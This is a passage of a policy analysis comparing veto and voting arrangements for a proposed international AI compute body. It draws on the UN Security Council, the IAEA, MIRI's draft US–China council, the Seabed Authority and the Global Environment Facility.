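Since then, Russia has cast at least two more vetoes and China at least one. Counts differ. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Does the UN Security Council Do?* lists 162 vetoes for Russia and 95 for the United States as of August 2026.

Permanent members use the veto when they lack a majority. During the UN's first two decades, when most members leaned towards the West, the Soviet Union vetoed often and the United States never did. The United States cast its first veto in 1970, after decolonisation had changed the membership, and has used the veto more than any other member since. A government that has many allies when it joins a compute body might therefore think it doesn't need a veto, but regret not having one 20 years later.

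Permanent members cast 47 vetoes between 2015 and 2024, at more than three times the annual rate of the previous 25 years. Since 2022 the General Assembly has held a debate after nearly every veto, but Security Council Report concludes that these debates have not reduced use of the veto.

When governments drop a draft resolution because they expect a veto, diplomats call it a "pocket veto". Nobody knows how many drafts have been dropped this way, because a draft usually becomes an official document only if its sponsors expect it to pass. Security Council Report considers that explicit or implied veto threats prevented meaningful action on atrocities in Rwanda, Sri Lanka and Sudan. The veto power of France and the United Kingdom may still have had influence since 1989, when they last used it.

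An expected veto can also push states to act outside the organisation. NATO members feared a Russian and possibly a Chinese veto, so in 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo without asking the Council for authorisation. If A expected B to veto a training run, A might take its machines out of the pool and train the model alone.

### Stopping a rival's draft without passing one

In October 2026 Russia and the United States each failed to get the Security Council to pass a resolution on Western Sahara, which Morocco controls and the Polisario Front, an independence movement, also claims. The American draft would have replaced the UN's peacekeeping mission there and supported Moroccan sovereignty. It won 11 votes (Xinhua, *Security Council fails to renew mandate of UN mission for Western Sahara*, 2026), but Russia vetoed it. Russia then proposed simply extending the mission for one year. That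 draft got three votes in favour, one against and 11 abstentions, so the United States did not need its veto to block it (Lederer, *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*, 2026).

The mission's mandate expired the next day because it needed a vote to continue. Russia blocked the American text but lost the mission it wanted to keep. If the mandate had been open-ended, the same veto would have preserved the mission. The default therefore mattered much as it did for CERN's agreement with the institute at Dubna.

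Drafters can even design the default so that a blocking vote produces a new decision. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, a complaint by one of the parties would restore UN sanctions unless the Council adopted a resolution to keep them lifted. A permanent member could therefore restore sanctions by vetoing the resolution. France, Germany and the United Kingdom complained in 2025. The draft resolution to keep sanctions lifted won only four votes (SCProcedure, *Multiple draft resolutions put to a vote on the same immediate issue*, 2025), so it failed without a veto and the sanctions returned.

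A year later, Russia and China vetoed an American proposal to extend the work of the experts who monitored those sanctions (Lederer, 2026, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*). The sanctions stayed in force because they needed no renewal. In a compute body with a clause like the one in the Iran deal, one member with a veto could complain about another's laboratory and then veto restoring the laboratory's access to compute. Because either member could do this to the other, both might want independent inspectors to confirm a complaint before it took effect.

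### Trading vetoes for approvals

A state that cannot win enough votes for its own project can still block other states' projects until they support it. The UN's early disputes over membership worked this way. According to Sievers and Daws in *Veto statistics adjusted to show votes on issues of international peace*, the Soviet Union vetoed dozens of applications, mainly because it believed the West was unfairly trying to keep out its Eastern European allies. In December 1955 the two sides agreed to admit 16 new members as a package, including four Soviet allies (Albania, Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania) that had failed to win enough support on their own.

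Suppose that A and B each want a training run in the example body, and that the runs have these values to the two rivals, in arbitrary units:

| Project | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| A's run | +10 | −3 |
| B's run | −5 | +8 |
| Both runs | +5 | +5 |

If the board votes on each run separately, A and B veto each other's. Both gain if they approve the two runs together. They still need votes from three of the other five members, but could offer them machine time in return. If B's run would harm A by more than 10, A would refuse the package, so threatening a veto cannot win approval for every project.

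B could go further and threaten to block everything, including the medical and climate research that C to G want. C to G would then have a reason to press A to approve B's run. Carrying out the threat would also hurt B, because the machines would sit idle and B would lose its own time on them. The threat is more believable if B has plenty of compute outside the pool and can wait. A can reply with the same threat, in which case the smaller members suffer most.

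Such trades could defeat the purpose of a body meant to prevent dangerous training. A and B might each approve the other's risky run to get their own approved, although everyone would bear the risks. Requiring separate votes would not stop them, since they could agree in advance how to vote. Drafters could limit the vetoes to the largest runs and let a majority approve routine research. B could then no longer block routine research to win concessions, but it could still trade its approval of one large run for approval of another.

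### Aid to elected members

The United States has a veto, but it needs at least eight other votes to pass anything. This may explain why it gives more aid to countries while they sit on the Council. *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (Kuziemko and Werker, 2006) compares the aid that developing countries received while on the Council with what they received at other times between 1946 and 2001. During a term, American aid rose by 59 percent, or about $16 million a year for an average developing country, and aid from UN agencies rose by 8 percent, or about $1 million a year.

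The increase in aid to elected members was larger in years when the Council's votes mattered more, which Kuziemko and Werker measured by how often the New York Times wrote about the Council. In the most important years, the extra aid was about $45 million from the United States and $8 million from the UN. American aid rose around the time of a country's election and returned to normal soon after its term ended.

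The results don't show how many votes the money changed. Some recipients would have voted with the United States anyway, and others may have received aid as a courtesy because American diplomats now had to deal with their governments every week. It is also unclear whether a seat benefits the country. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith found in 2010 that the economies of elected members shrank by 3.5 percent relative to those of other countries over the two-year term and the two years after it. Elected members also became less democratic. Aid can rise while an economy does badly, so these findings don't contradict the aid figures, but they are evidence against treating a seat as a simple windfall. The World Bank's extra projects for Council members raise the same doubt.

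If A and B held vetoes in the example body, A could still offer machine time to win over three of C to G, but only for projects that B would tolerate. Under equal votes without vetoes, A could use the same offers to pass projects that B opposed. B's veto therefore protects it from the votes A can win with machine time as well as from A's own votes.

### Regular seats without a veto at the IAEA

The IAEA's Board of Governors has 35 members. Each year the outgoing Board designates 13 of them, mainly the states "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", including the production of raw materials such as uranium. It also designates the most advanced state in any region that would otherwise have no designated member. The agency's General Conference elects the other 22 for two-year terms. The Board designates the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom every year, along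 with a few others such as Japan and Canada.

Every Board member has one vote, and most decisions need a simple majority of those voting yes or no. Forethought lists the budget and the choice of Director General among the exceptions, which need two thirds. If all 35 members vote, 12 can block such a decision, so the 13 designated members could block one together, but no single member could.

In June 2025 the IAEA Board of Governors found that Iran had violated its nuclear safeguards obligations. Nineteen members voted in favour, three voted against and 11 abstained. Russia and China voted against the decision but could not block it, whereas either could have vetoed it at the Security Council.

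The great powers may accept majority votes at the IAEA partly because they can veto any later sanctions at the Security Council. The IAEA's Board can report a violation and suspend the agency's own assistance, but only the Security Council can order sanctions that bind all states. Belfield's proposed AI agency would have no such second stage if countries that failed certification automatically lost access to imported chips. A country that depended on those chips would then have good reason to demand a veto over certification, while one that made its own would have less to fear from being outvoted.

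### A seat for the states most advanced in AI

A regular seat for the states most advanced in AI would mainly let them take part in every negotiation and see staff proposals early, without ever having to campaign for election. It would not let them stop a rival's training run. Still, developing countries got more World Bank money while they sat on its board, which suggests that presence alone can be valuable.

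Suppose the example body delegated decisions to a board of five with equal votes. A, B and C, the three most advanced members, would have permanent seats, and D to G would rotate through the other two. Three votes would pass a project. Each member's index would be 20 percent while it was on the board, so D to G, each serving half the time, would average 10 percent. A would have twice the power of G over time, but any three other board members could still approve a project over A's objection.

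Members would also have to agree on what "advanced" means. A count of the best models would favour the United States and China. If the rule also covered essential supplies, as the IAEA's does, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would have strong claims because of their chipmaking equipment and memory chips. Taiwan would have one of the strongest claims, but most governments do not recognise it as a state.

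The IAEA's Board could depart from the test when it filled designated seats. In 1977 it gave Africa's designated seat to Egypt instead of South Africa, which was clearly ahead in nuclear technology but isolated because of apartheid. There may have been good reasons to exclude South Africa, but a majority on an AI body could use the same power to deny a rival its seat. A and B would probably want the treaty to name them, which would protect them from such a vote but also keep them on the board if another country overtook them in AI.

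## The MIRI draft agreement and its US–China council

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, published a draft AI agreement that names the two leading powers, the United States and China, and gives no other country a vote. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone uses present methods to build superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) therefore propose that the two countries lead a coalition to prevent anyone from building it, possibly for decades. They offer the text as an example and call its numbers guesses.

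### What would need approval

The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, requires approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and allows smaller runs without approval. Belfield estimates that GPT-4 took 20 times the 10²⁴ limit to train, and the Chinese company DeepSeek used about three times the limit to train its V3 model. Forethought's US-majority project would require permission only above 10²⁷ FLOP, which is 100,000 times MIRI's threshold for approval.

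Members must put any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. A laboratory could therefore use unmonitored machines to complete a run that needs approval, but would struggle to complete a banned one.

The draft presumes approval for sales of AI chips between members, but sales of chipmaking equipment need the consent of both the United States and China. The Netherlands, for example, could not sell a lithography machine to South Korea if Washington or Beijing objected. The two powers could also cap the number of AI chips that members produce each year.

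### Two votes and a technical body

Article III sets up an Executive Council and a Coalition Technical Body. The Council starts with the United States and China as its only members. It sets policy, adopts the budget and appoints the technical body's Director-General for a four-year term, renewable once. Both members must agree to any Council decision. The technical body tracks chips, reviews training runs and proposes rules, but either Council member can veto its decisions.

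| Decision | Who acts first | If the United States and China disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Technical body | The run does not start |
| Exemption for a class of safe uses | Director-General | The exemption fails |
| Emergency change to a threshold | Director-General | The old threshold returns after 30 days |
| Inspection of a suspected secret site | Any member, by request | No inspection takes place |
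| Recall of the Director-General | Council | The Director-General stays |
| Treaty amendment | Council | The treaty stays as it is |

If A and B formed such a council in the example body, each would have a Shapley–Shubik index of 50 percent and C to G would each have zero. C to G could not block any project, whereas with vetoes like those at the Security Council, any three of them could block a project that both A and B wanted.

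The inspection rule has a weakness, since a Council member suspected of a secret run can veto the inspection of its own site. The draft relies on other checks. Each of the two powers runs its own intelligence effort and receives everything the technical body learns. As a last resort, Article XII lets any member sabotage or even bomb machines being used to build superintelligence, without a prior vote. The Council reviews such attacks afterwards, but an attacker with a seat could presumably block a finding against itself.

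### One application from Brazil

Suppose a university in Brazil wants to train a medical model with 5 × 10²³ FLOP, which would take about 11 days on 512 H100s. Brazil must first report the run to the technical body and provide all the code and data, along with an estimate of the computation. The body's staff may refuse the run if they cannot see enough of the data, and the code may use only methods on an approved list.

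Even if the technical body is satisfied, the university cannot start until American and Chinese inspectors present at the data centre also give written approval, as Article IV requires. Either may refuse or demand changes. The technical body can pause the run later if the model shows worrying abilities.

Brazil has no vote at any stage. Article IV sets no deadline for the inspectors and does not require them to give a reason, so a great power could delay applications by sending too few inspectors. Brazil could complain to the Council, but the power that refused its application could block a ruling there.

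The same rule applies to the United States and China. An American company would need a Chinese inspector's signature for a run of this size, and a Chinese company would need an American inspector's. Neither government could force through a run that the other opposed, even on its own territory.

### When silence means consent

Brazil might do better with an exemption. The Director-General may exempt uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars from the 10²⁴ limit, or make approval by the technical body the default for smaller runs of that kind. An exemption stands unless the United States or China vetoes it. It is unclear whether inspectors would still have to sign for each run.

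This default matters most when a government has no strong opinion. Suppose each power independently favours 60 percent of proposals, opposes 10 percent and does not respond to the rest. If both must approve, 36 percent of proposals (0.6²) pass. If proposals stand unless one power objects, 81 percent (0.9²) pass. Either power can block any proposal under both rules, but under the second it must object openly. That might annoy groups at home, such as hospitals if it vetoed an exemption for medical models.

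If delay would pose a security risk, the Director-General may change a training threshold immediately, presumably to lower it, but the change lapses after 30 days unless both the United States and China approve it. It is unclear from Article III whether either country could veto the change sooner, or whether the Director-General could reissue it after it lapses.

The wording on ordinary changes is inconsistent. Article III lets the technical body "propose" them, which suggests that both powers must approve. Article XIV lets it "change" definitions subject to a veto, which suggests that a change takes effect unless one of them objects. Negotiators would need to settle this, because under the second reading a change could take effect without a busy or distracted government noticing.

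Disagreement stops individual runs, but it can also stop members from tightening the limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a permitted run of 10²⁴ FLOP three years from now would achieve as much as a run of 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP with today's methods, which is more than Belfield's figure for GPT-4. The draft restricts research on algorithms to slow this progress. If some progress continued despite the restrictions, one power could keep the threshold too high by withholding its approval for 30 days.

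### Why the Council has only two members

Scher and colleagues give the United States and China control because no agreement would work without both. They estimate that an American pause alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. They also want few governments involved in changing the rules, so that the Council can respond quickly to advances in AI. Because the two countries distrust each other, each gets a veto and its own means of verification.

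MIRI concedes that the plan "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk", since governments could misuse centralised computing, monitored training runs and records of what researchers are doing. It considers the current course more dangerous, because one to ten people might end up controlling superintelligence. That danger is a reason to stop the race, but it doesn't justify letting only two governments decide which uses of compute are safe.

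The draft gives other states some access. The Council may invite selected members to its debates, every member sends a representative to the division that defines restricted research, and all may attend a review conference every three years. They may also recommend amendments, which the Council can ignore. Only the Council's members have to fund the regular budget.

Other states would have little protection against commercial rivalry. The technical body would share information about their training runs with the American and Chinese governments, whose companies might compete with theirs. Either government could refuse a promising foreign run and present the refusal as a safety decision.

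A state would gain little by leaving, because it must give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its larger clusters and its chipmaking equipment. Under this draft, C could not leave with its 10 percent of the pool, whereas A could threaten to leave with half of it in the example body with equal votes.

Some states would have more influence before signing the agreement than after. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the lithography machines used for the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors. The draft leaves room for countries with such leverage to negotiate a Council seat. Taiwan's political status makes a seat unlikely, and Scher and colleagues suggest that it declare itself bound by the agreement without joining, as it does with the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. Taiwan would then have to follow rules on its main export without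 a formal say in them.

### Collusion and deadlock

The United States and China each hold a veto on MIRI's Council, so neither can act alone, but together they can act without any other member's consent. On the UN Security Council, a resolution they both supported would still need nine votes. On MIRI's Council, they could accept exemptions for each other's large runs while the 10²⁴ limit still applied to everyone else. If the Director-General refused to propose the exemptions, they could amend the treaty. Such a deal is less likely if both governments fear superintelligence, but each might trust its own laboratory more than the evidence justified. Drafters could let, say, a third of the other members block any exemption from the limit, which would leave both vetoes intact.

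More Council members would make collusion harder and deadlock more likely. The table is still based on the assumption that each member favours 60 percent of proposals and opposes 10 percent, independently of the others.

| Council members | Proposals that pass if all must approve (%) | Proposals that pass unless one objects (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36 | 81 |
| 5 | 8 | 59 |
| 7 | 3 | 48 |

These results suggest that a larger Council should let the technical body's routine decisions stand unless a member objects, and require unanimous approval only for a few major ones. They are not forecasts, because governments would bargain instead of deciding independently.

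Adding a member to the Council requires the consent of both the United States and China, so China could keep Japan off and the United States could keep Russia off. A new member would not automatically gain control over individual runs, because Article IV requires signatures only from American and Chinese inspectors.

Deadlock over the budget or the next Director-General could do more damage than deadlock over one training run. The draft has no fallback for either. Without a Director-General, nobody could make emergency changes to the thresholds. A power that wanted weaker enforcement might be content to leave the post empty.

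### The US–China talks of autumn 2026

The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). That setting could make it easier to exchange concessions on AI for lower tariffs. Later that month, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington and agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists both agreements but no joint body with power over AI. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel.

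In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue involved no commitment to slow AI development.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI and discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said they had also agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither side has explained how this would work, according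 to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

None of the reported terms gives either government a say over the other's training runs, or over a third country's. Scher and colleagues outline a possible staged route to their agreement, and the incident channel resembles part of the second stage. But in that stage the two governments would also notify each other of major training runs and disclose where their data centres are. They would negotiate joint limits in the third stage and create the Council only in the fourth.

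American chip policy has moved away from the draft's terms. BigGo Finance reports that the United States tightened limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the Shenzhen meeting. Under MIRI's draft, the same sales would normally go ahead, and the chips would be monitored after delivery.

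## The Seabed Authority and the Global Environment Facility: rules that need several groups to agree

MIRI's draft gives a vote only to the United States and China. Two older organisations give other countries a vote too, and protect powerful states by requiring formal decisions to have support from more than one kind of member. The International Seabed Authority approves applications to explore and mine the deep sea floor, and the Global Environment Facility (GEF) pays for environmental projects in developing countries.

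### Groups on the Seabed Authority's Council

The Authority has about 170 member states and controls mining on the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, where lumps of rock called nodules contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. Companies explore there under contract with the Authority. Nobody has mined there commercially yet, and members are still negotiating the mining rules, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026).

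The International Seabed Authority's Assembly, which includes all its members, elects a Council of 36 states with one vote each. The Authority's *Consolidation of Part XI of the Convention and the Implementation Agreement* (2025) sets out five groups of Council seats, most of which also form chambers.

| Group | Seats | Chamber |
|---|---|---|
| Large consumers or importers of the minerals | 4 | Its own |
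| Largest investors in seabed mining | 4 | Its own |
| Major exporters of the same minerals from land | 4 | Its own |
| Developing states with special interests, such as islands and landlocked countries | 6 | Developing states |
| States elected for regional balance | 18 | Developing states, or none for developed states |

The Council tries to reach consensus first. If that fails, most decisions of substance need two thirds of the members present and voting, and no chamber may have a majority opposed. When all 36 members vote, 24 must be in favour. Thirteen opponents spread across the Council can block a decision, but so can three in the same four-member chamber. A two-to-two split in a chamber does not block a decision.

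Similar groups could represent different interests in compute. If the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea sat in a four-member chamber for suppliers of chips and chipmaking equipment, they could together block a decision even if they owned few large clusters.

The Authority's Council must make some decisions by consensus, including those on mining rules, revenue sharing and treaty amendments, meaning that no member formally objects. Any one of its 36 members can therefore hold up the mining rules. By July 2026, 46 countries supported a moratorium or pause on mining. But a deadline weakens this veto. If a state whose company intends to apply for a mining contract asks for the rules, the Council has two years to finish them. After that, it must "consider and provisionally approve" a pending application without them. Nauru invoked this clause in 2021, and the Council missed the deadline. Members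 have disagreed about whether the wording obliges them to approve an application.

### Approval unless every chamber objects

Individual applications follow a different voting rule. A company or government submits a plan of work to the Legal and Technical Commission, whose 41 members the Council elects for their expertise. The Commission can recommend a plan by a simple majority of those voting. Under the 1994 agreement, which revised the original treaty of 1982, the Council can reject a recommended plan only by a two-thirds majority of members voting, including a majority in every chamber. If the Council does not act within a set period, normally 60 days, the plan counts as approved.

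Suppose that 34 of the 36 members want to reject a recommended plan, and the other two sit in the four-member investors' chamber. That chamber splits two to two, so it has no majority for rejection and the plan goes ahead. A state that sponsors an application and sits in a four-member chamber therefore needs only one ally there to prevent the application's rejection.

The chambers protect objectors in ordinary votes, but they protect applicants once the Commission has recommended a plan. If the Commission advises against a plan or makes no recommendation, the Council can approve it only under the general rule, with 24 of 36 votes and no chamber opposed. A majority of the Commission, 21 people if all vote, can therefore determine whether an applicant needs the support of 24 states or only two.

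The 1982 treaty had protected applicants even more. The Council could reject a recommended plan only by consensus among its members, excluding the applicant's own state or sponsor, so any other member could save the plan by opposing its rejection. Governments presumably wanted to reassure companies that had to spend heavily on exploration before they could mine.

The Commission's role is part of a wider division of work between the Authority's organs. Wolfrum (1995) pointed out that many decisions need one organ to make a proposal and another to take the final decision, and that the 1994 agreement strengthened this division. On matters that the Council also handles, the Assembly must act on the Council's recommendation or send it back. Most members have no Council seat, so they have little control over the agenda.

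In July 2026 the Council followed the Commission's recommendation and extended an exploration contract held by Nauru Ocean Resources, a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company. The Authority was still investigating whether the subsidiary had broken its obligations, and Greenpeace had urged the Council to use the decision to respond to mining plans outside the treaty. France, Germany and several other states said that approval did not prejudge the investigation. If the rule for new plans also covers extensions, opponents would have needed a two-thirds vote and a majority in every chamber to stop the extension.

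### Two chambers in the example body

Suppose the seven-member example body put A and B in one chamber and C to G in the other, and approval needed a majority in each. A majority of two is both members, so either A or B could stop any project. A project would also need the votes of three of C to G. The winning coalitions are the same as under a five-vote rule with written vetoes for A and B.

Under the Authority's general rule, by contrast, a chamber blocks a decision only if a majority of its members vote against it. For their chamber to block a project, A and B would both have to vote no. If A supported the project and B opposed it, their chamber would be tied, and the project could pass with the votes of A and any four of C to G.

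If a recommended project went ahead unless both chambers rejected it, A could save its own project with one vote. The project would go ahead even if B and all five smaller members voted against it.

| Rule | Combinations of votes that approve a project (of 128) | Shapley–Shubik index of A and B, each | Shapley–Shubik index of C to G, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds in favour, with a majority in each chamber | 16 | 35.7 | 5.7 |
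| Two thirds in favour, with no chamber's majority opposed | 28 | 16.7 | 13.3 |
| Approved unless two thirds, with a majority in each chamber, reject it | 112 | 35.7 | 5.7 |

The indices in the first and last rows are identical because any coalition that can approve a project under one rule can reject it under the other. For A and B, the 35.7 percent is power to block projects in the first row and power to pass them in the last, a difference that a negotiator who looked only at the index would miss.

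Who sits in each chamber matters as much as the majority it requires. If C joined A and B in their chamber, two of the three votes would be enough to approve a project, and neither great power would have a veto. The other chamber would then have only four members, and any two of them could block approval. F and G, which together supply 6 percent of the compute, could stop a project that everyone else wanted. At the Authority, the Assembly draws up the lists of states that qualify for each specialised group, and each group nominates its own candidates.

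Approval by default would suit routine research on shared machines, where a bad decision does limited harm. It would be a poor rule for the largest training runs, because if the technical body approved a dangerous run by A, B could not win a vote to stop it. Under MIRI's draft, either power could veto the technical body's approval. Drafters could use approval by default below a compute threshold and require each chamber to vote in favour above it.

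### Two majorities at the Global Environment Facility

The GEF began in 1991 as a World Bank pilot programme. Developing countries wanted decisions to be made more democratically, and in 1994 a new founding agreement replaced the Bank's weighted voting, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 15–19 December 2025* (2025). Boisson de Chazournes (2005), in *The Global Environment Facility (GEF)*, explains that the new Council had to represent all participants fairly while recognising what donors paid. Developing countries hold 16 of the Council's 32 seats, developed countries hold 14, and central and eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union hold two (Global Environment Facility, 2023).

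This Council approves the work programme, which lists the projects to be funded. The Global Environment Facility's *Rules of Procedure for the GEF Council* (2024) requires a proposal put to a formal vote to have the support of 60 percent of all participating countries and of countries that made 60 percent of all contributions. Both percentages are of the full total, so absences count against a proposal. A Council member who represents several countries may cast each country's votes separately. If the IMF had this rule, Dominica's votes would not have to count in favour of a loan that Dominica opposed.

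*Governance of the GEF* (Pérez del Castillo, 2009) reports that the GEF had 177 participants in 2009, so a proposal needed support from 107 of them and 71 could block it. An evaluation by the GEF Independent Evaluation Office (2017) found that only 39 countries had ever contributed. The donors were too few to pass a proposal alone, and the other countries could not pass one without them because approval also depended on contributions and they had made none.

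In the example body, a 60 percent majority requires five of the seven members. A can block a project alone because the others supply only 50 percent of the compute, but B cannot because the others supply 80 percent. Any three members can also block a project together, because only four would remain in favour. A project therefore needs A and any four others. The binding version of CERN's financial test has the same requirement, so A's Shapley–Shubik index is again 42.9 percent.

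B would much prefer the two chambers, where it has a veto if both must approve a decision. Under the GEF's rule, a member needs more than 40 percent of contributions to block a decision alone. If compute were divided as Epoch AI estimated in May 2025, the United States could block decisions alone, but China could not.

The GEF counts contributions cumulatively, which would work poorly for compute. Suppose A supplied half the machine time for five years and then stopped, while the others continued as before. A would keep its veto for two more years, because its share would fall below 40 percent only in the third. Counting old and new chips equally would distort the shares further, since a year on an old chip does much less work than a year on a new one. A compute body could count only recent contributions and adjust them for performance.

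Donors also have influence before projects reach a vote. They negotiate new contributions to the fund every four years, and the GEF Independent Evaluation Office found that they have more say in these negotiations than representatives of the environmental treaties the GEF serves. Development banks, UN bodies and other agencies then prepare the projects. The treaty representatives thought competition among these agencies influenced which projects were selected more than careful discussion of environmental priorities did.

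### How often members hold formal votes

There appears to be no published count of formal votes on substance for either organisation, and the chambers and the double majority may never have decided a question. Members of the Seabed Authority do vote in elections. In 2024 they chose Leticia Carvalho of Brazil over the incumbent as Secretary-General by 79 votes to 34, according to the Associated Press (*International Seabed Authority elects new secretary general amid concerns over deep-sea mining*, 2024). During the pandemic, the Council used a silence procedure for urgent decisions (International Seabed Authority, 2021). Low attendance may be another reason to avoid votes. Only 85 member states attended the Assembly in July 2026, apparently just short of the majority needed for a quorum.

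The GEF Council makes all its decisions by consensus, according to the GEF Independent Evaluation Office's *Global Environment Facility Fund (GEF)*. If consensus is impossible, any Council member may demand a formal vote. The vote normally waits until the next meeting, and regular meetings take place only in June and December, so a single objector could delay a decision by about six months.

Consensus may not always give each member a veto. In 2020 the GEF's Council adopted a work programme despite China's objection to a project in Bhutan and recorded the objection in a footnote, according to a Strat News Global report relayed by Drive to Kerala (2020). If the account is accurate, the chair treated the matter as settled because most members supported Bhutan. China could have asked for a formal vote but would probably have lost.

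Between meetings, the GEF's chief executive can propose a decision that takes effect unless a member objects within a set period of at least two weeks. If the decision involves money, at least two thirds of the Council members must also reply. A single objection sends the proposal to the next meeting, whereas an objector to a recommended plan at the Seabed Authority needs the support of two thirds of the Council to block it.

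### The United States outside the Authority

The United States rejected the 1982 treaty's seabed rules and has never joined the Authority. But in 1994 it and other developed countries won significant concessions, according to UNCLOS Debate, a website on the treaty. The chambers and a guaranteed seat among the large consumers both date from that year. The seat is for the country that had the largest economy on 16 November 1994, the day the treaty took effect. That country was the United States, and because the date is fixed, China cannot take the seat by overtaking the US economy.

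The United States signed the 1994 agreement, but the Senate has never voted on the treaty. In 2012, 34 senators declared their opposition, exactly enough to deny it the necessary two thirds. Many of them objected to paying royalties to an international body and to limits on American sovereignty. Forethought suggests that the United States stayed out because the Authority would not accept weighted voting. This is doubtful, because as a member the United States would have a guaranteed Council seat and could veto the mining rules and the sharing of revenue, which both require consensus. A compute treaty could also fail in a great power's legislature, even if it met all of that country's demands in the negotiations.

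In March 2025 The Metals Company's American subsidiary announced that it would apply to mine in international waters under US law. Carvalho warned that mining outside the Authority would violate international law. The Trump administration has nevertheless sped up the permit process. It certified the company's exploration application, the first certification of this kind since Trump took office, and conservation groups sued over it on 30 September 2026, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). Schuler's *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move* (2026) says that a second company had already reported progress with a Pacific application.

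By early November the United States had not decided whether to let The Metals Company mine. The responsible agency expected to rule by mid-December, and the company's shares rose 13 percent on the news (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026). Later in November the administration awarded its first exploration leases for seabed minerals, but these cover American federal waters (Tomassoni, *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*, 2026), where the Authority has no jurisdiction.

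Other countries have protested but have not stopped the process. The applications outside the treaty overlap with about 80,000 square kilometres that the Authority has reserved for its own mining arm, which is meant to help developing countries take part. China, Russia and the African members raised concerns about this overlap in July. Members may not recognise mining claims made outside the treaty, so a company with only an American permit might struggle to sell its metal in their markets, though how much won't be clear until a company has metal to sell.

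The Metals Company holds a contract with the Authority through its Nauruan subsidiary while applying to the US government through its American one. A great power outside a compute body could similarly attract laboratories from member countries by offering them machines without the body's conditions.

This is still imperfect evidence of how a great power would react to losing a vote, because the United States never joined the Authority or accepted the rules it is ignoring. A member that left a compute body would be abandoning rules it had agreed to.

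### Leaving with the chips

A state that holds most of the chips could, in most respects, leave a compute body more easily than a state could leave the Seabed Authority. Under the seabed treaty, the nodules belong to humankind as a whole, and a company needs others to accept its right to take them. A state that trains a model in its own data centres uses property that it or its companies already own. Its machines are also already running, while commercial seabed mining has not begun.

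Any country may withdraw from the GEF by giving notice, but the money it has already paid presumably stays in the fund. If Country A left the compute body, it would take its machines with it, unless the body had placed them in other countries or bought them outright.

The main limit on this exit is that foreign suppliers could threaten to withhold chips and chipmaking equipment. The threat would work slowly because A could keep using the chips it already had, so the suppliers would have more influence over A's plans for the next generation of models than over a training run already under way. If they carried out the threat, they would lose their largest customer, and some of them also rely on the United States for their defence.

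What A loses by leaving also depends on the body's purpose. If the body only shares machine time, A loses some goodwill and access to the other half of the pool. If it also limits training, A's departure would probably free B from the limits too. A's laboratories could then train without those limits, but A would lose its say over B's laboratories. A would be worse off if it feared B's models more than it valued its own freedom to train.

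The approval rule would affect which power had more reason to leave. If each project needed approval from both chambers, B could veto A's runs, and A might carry them out alone. If recommended projects stood unless both chambers rejected them, A could protect its runs without leaving, but B could not stop them and might see little point in accepting limits itself. B would take only 20 percent of the pool if it left, but the body would then restrain only one of the two great powers it was meant to restrain.
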